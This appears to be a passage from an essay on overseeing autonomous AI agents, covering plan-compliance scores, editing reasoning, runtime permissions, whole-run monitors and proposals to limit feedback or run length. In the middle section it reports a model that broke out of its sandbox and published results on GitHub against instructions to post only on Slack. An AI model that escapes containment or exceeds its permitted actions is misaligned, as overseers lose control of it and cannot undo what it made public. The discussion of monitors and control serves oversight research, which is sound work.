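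An agent can leave out half the plan and still get a compliance score of 63%. The score is the cube root of the product of three fractions, which measure whether the planned stages occur, whether they occur in order, and whether the agent adds stages of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without reproducing the fault or testing the repair gets ½, ½ and 1, and the cube root of ¼ is 0.63.

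Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced plan violations and helped it succeed more often. Editing the plan was riskier, because even sensible additions, such as running the existing tests at the start, could make results worse if they didn't fit the way of working the model had learned in training. An overseer who adds a safety check to a plan before approving it may therefore get an agent that ignores the check or does the rest of the job less well.

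In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a simple grid world, editing an agent's reasoning text strongly changed which actions it preferred. Editing an internal signal that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. An overseer who can edit the reasoning text therefore has a strong way to influence the agent. But the agents' preferences usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last sentences may reveal little about how an agent chose.

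Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that a readable plan can help determine an agent's actions, but the architecture enforces the plan only if somebody builds it to. Overseers also cannot count on the reasoning becoming easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, or how well observers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, is lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

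### Watching the whole run

If an agent may depart from its plan, somebody has to watch what it does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. During an internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the competition's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then posted the results publicly.

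A reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with the plan "improve the training method, then post the results." OpenAI quickly closed the submission and could still stop the model, but it couldn't make the method private again because other competitors had already seen it and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time wasn't enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the series leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire run. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. When it replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,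 and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The company ran these tests itself on a small set of cases, and it published the results when the restored model had been in use for only several weeks.

A monitor could also compare an agent's actions with its approved plan, but this works well only if the agent normally keeps to its plans. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 runs depart from the plan harmlessly and one departs harmfully. An alarm for every departure would go off 701 times to catch one harmful run, and people would soon ignore it. If only nine runs departed harmlessly, the alarm would go off ten times, and someone could investigate each case. Making agents keep to their plans therefore helps oversight by making departures a more useful warning of harm, as well as by making the agents more predictable.

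Where an overseer can step in depends on how the agent is built. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* divides a typical agent into a learned model, which produces text, and a runtime, the ordinary software that turns the text into actions. Developers can put permissions, stopping rules, limits on retries and the agent's memory in the runtime. If the runtime has no permission to send money, the agent can't send money through it, whatever the model writes in its plan. Similarly, the relay between the bridge machine's memory and its motors stops the arm without changing the list. Such limits can still have flaws, as the hole in OpenAI's sandbox showed.

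The same paper compares this design with two others. In one, the AI only gives advice and people keep the power to act, but its recommendations can still influence them, and they may rely on it too much. In the other, the model learns when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes. Such agents may cope better with surprises, but they leave people fewer places to intervene from outside. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts a drift towards this last design unless somebody deliberately resists it, because training on the results of actions moves decisions from the runtime into the model.

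### Limiting feedback or the length of a run

Two proposals would limit what agents may do without a person involved, and neither requires anyone to understand the agent's plan. In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley suggests restricting AI systems that can change their behaviour in response to their own results. An open-loop paperclip machine can't improve itself when it makes too few paperclips, so a person has to improve it and can first ask whether more paperclips would be good. Worley would place a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AI systems.

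He lists several problems with his idea. No physical system is completely open-loop, and people can make a closed loop by connecting two open ones. A language model whose weights never change still responds to feedback if it has a memory. A closed-loop system could pass for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it. People would also keep improving open-loop systems, which might become dangerous anyway. He guesses that a moratorium might still make people 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

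One commenter objected that the proposal gets its safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley agreed that it would reduce capabilities and said this was the purpose. Another commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and some ovens depend on feedback. Engineers make these systems safer by limiting how far and how fast they can adjust themselves, and the commenter thought policy should start with such limits.

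A strict limit on feedback would also rule out the red button, since a machine can't respond to a signal it doesn't receive. Worley mainly worries about systems that use feedback to get better at reaching a target, so his rule could exempt commands to stop. But regulators would then have to decide which signals count as commands and which as feedback, and both might come through the same microphone.

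*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take before it has to consult a person. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe. A developer would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take by itself, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

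Osogami prefers to count actions because developers know what actions they have given an agent, while nobody can observe the full state of the world or list every route to a catastrophe. He also thinks existing rules rely too heavily on the amount of computation used in training, since an agent may get much of its ability from reasoning it does after training.

The bridge machine would satisfy Worley's rule because it uses no feedback, but Osogami's rule would forbid it to start on 10,000 actions without evidence from runs nearly as long. An agent that closely monitored its results and asked for permission every ten steps might satisfy Osogami's rule but break Worley's.

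Under Osogami's rule, an agent limited to ten steps would again have to stop for approval 100 times during a 1,000-step task. To raise the limit to 1,000 one step at a time, its developers would need 990 rounds of evidence, which would take 19 years at a week per round. Osogami says that his approach would slow the growth of autonomy and that this is intended.

Osogami also admits that length is only a rough guide to risk. A regulator has to decide which actions count, because a model may produce thousands of words of reasoning before it does anything that affects the world. Starting a program that runs for years could count as one action. Several agents might each stay within their limits but do something dangerous together by chance, and he has no solution to that. An agent also might not stop at its limit. He suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, but a counter in the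 runtime would depend less on what the agent had learned.

Another problem is that the count restarts after each approval, while the world stays as the agent left it. The girders, trench and piles that could together bring down the riverbank are at lines 900, 2,400 and 3,100, so with a limit of 1,000 actions they would be part of the machine's first, third and fourth runs. Osogami asks for evidence that a run is safe from any starting state people would normally encounter without the agent. But the fourth run starts from a bank that the machine has already loaded and cut into, so whoever approves it would need the records of the earlier runs as well as the new list.
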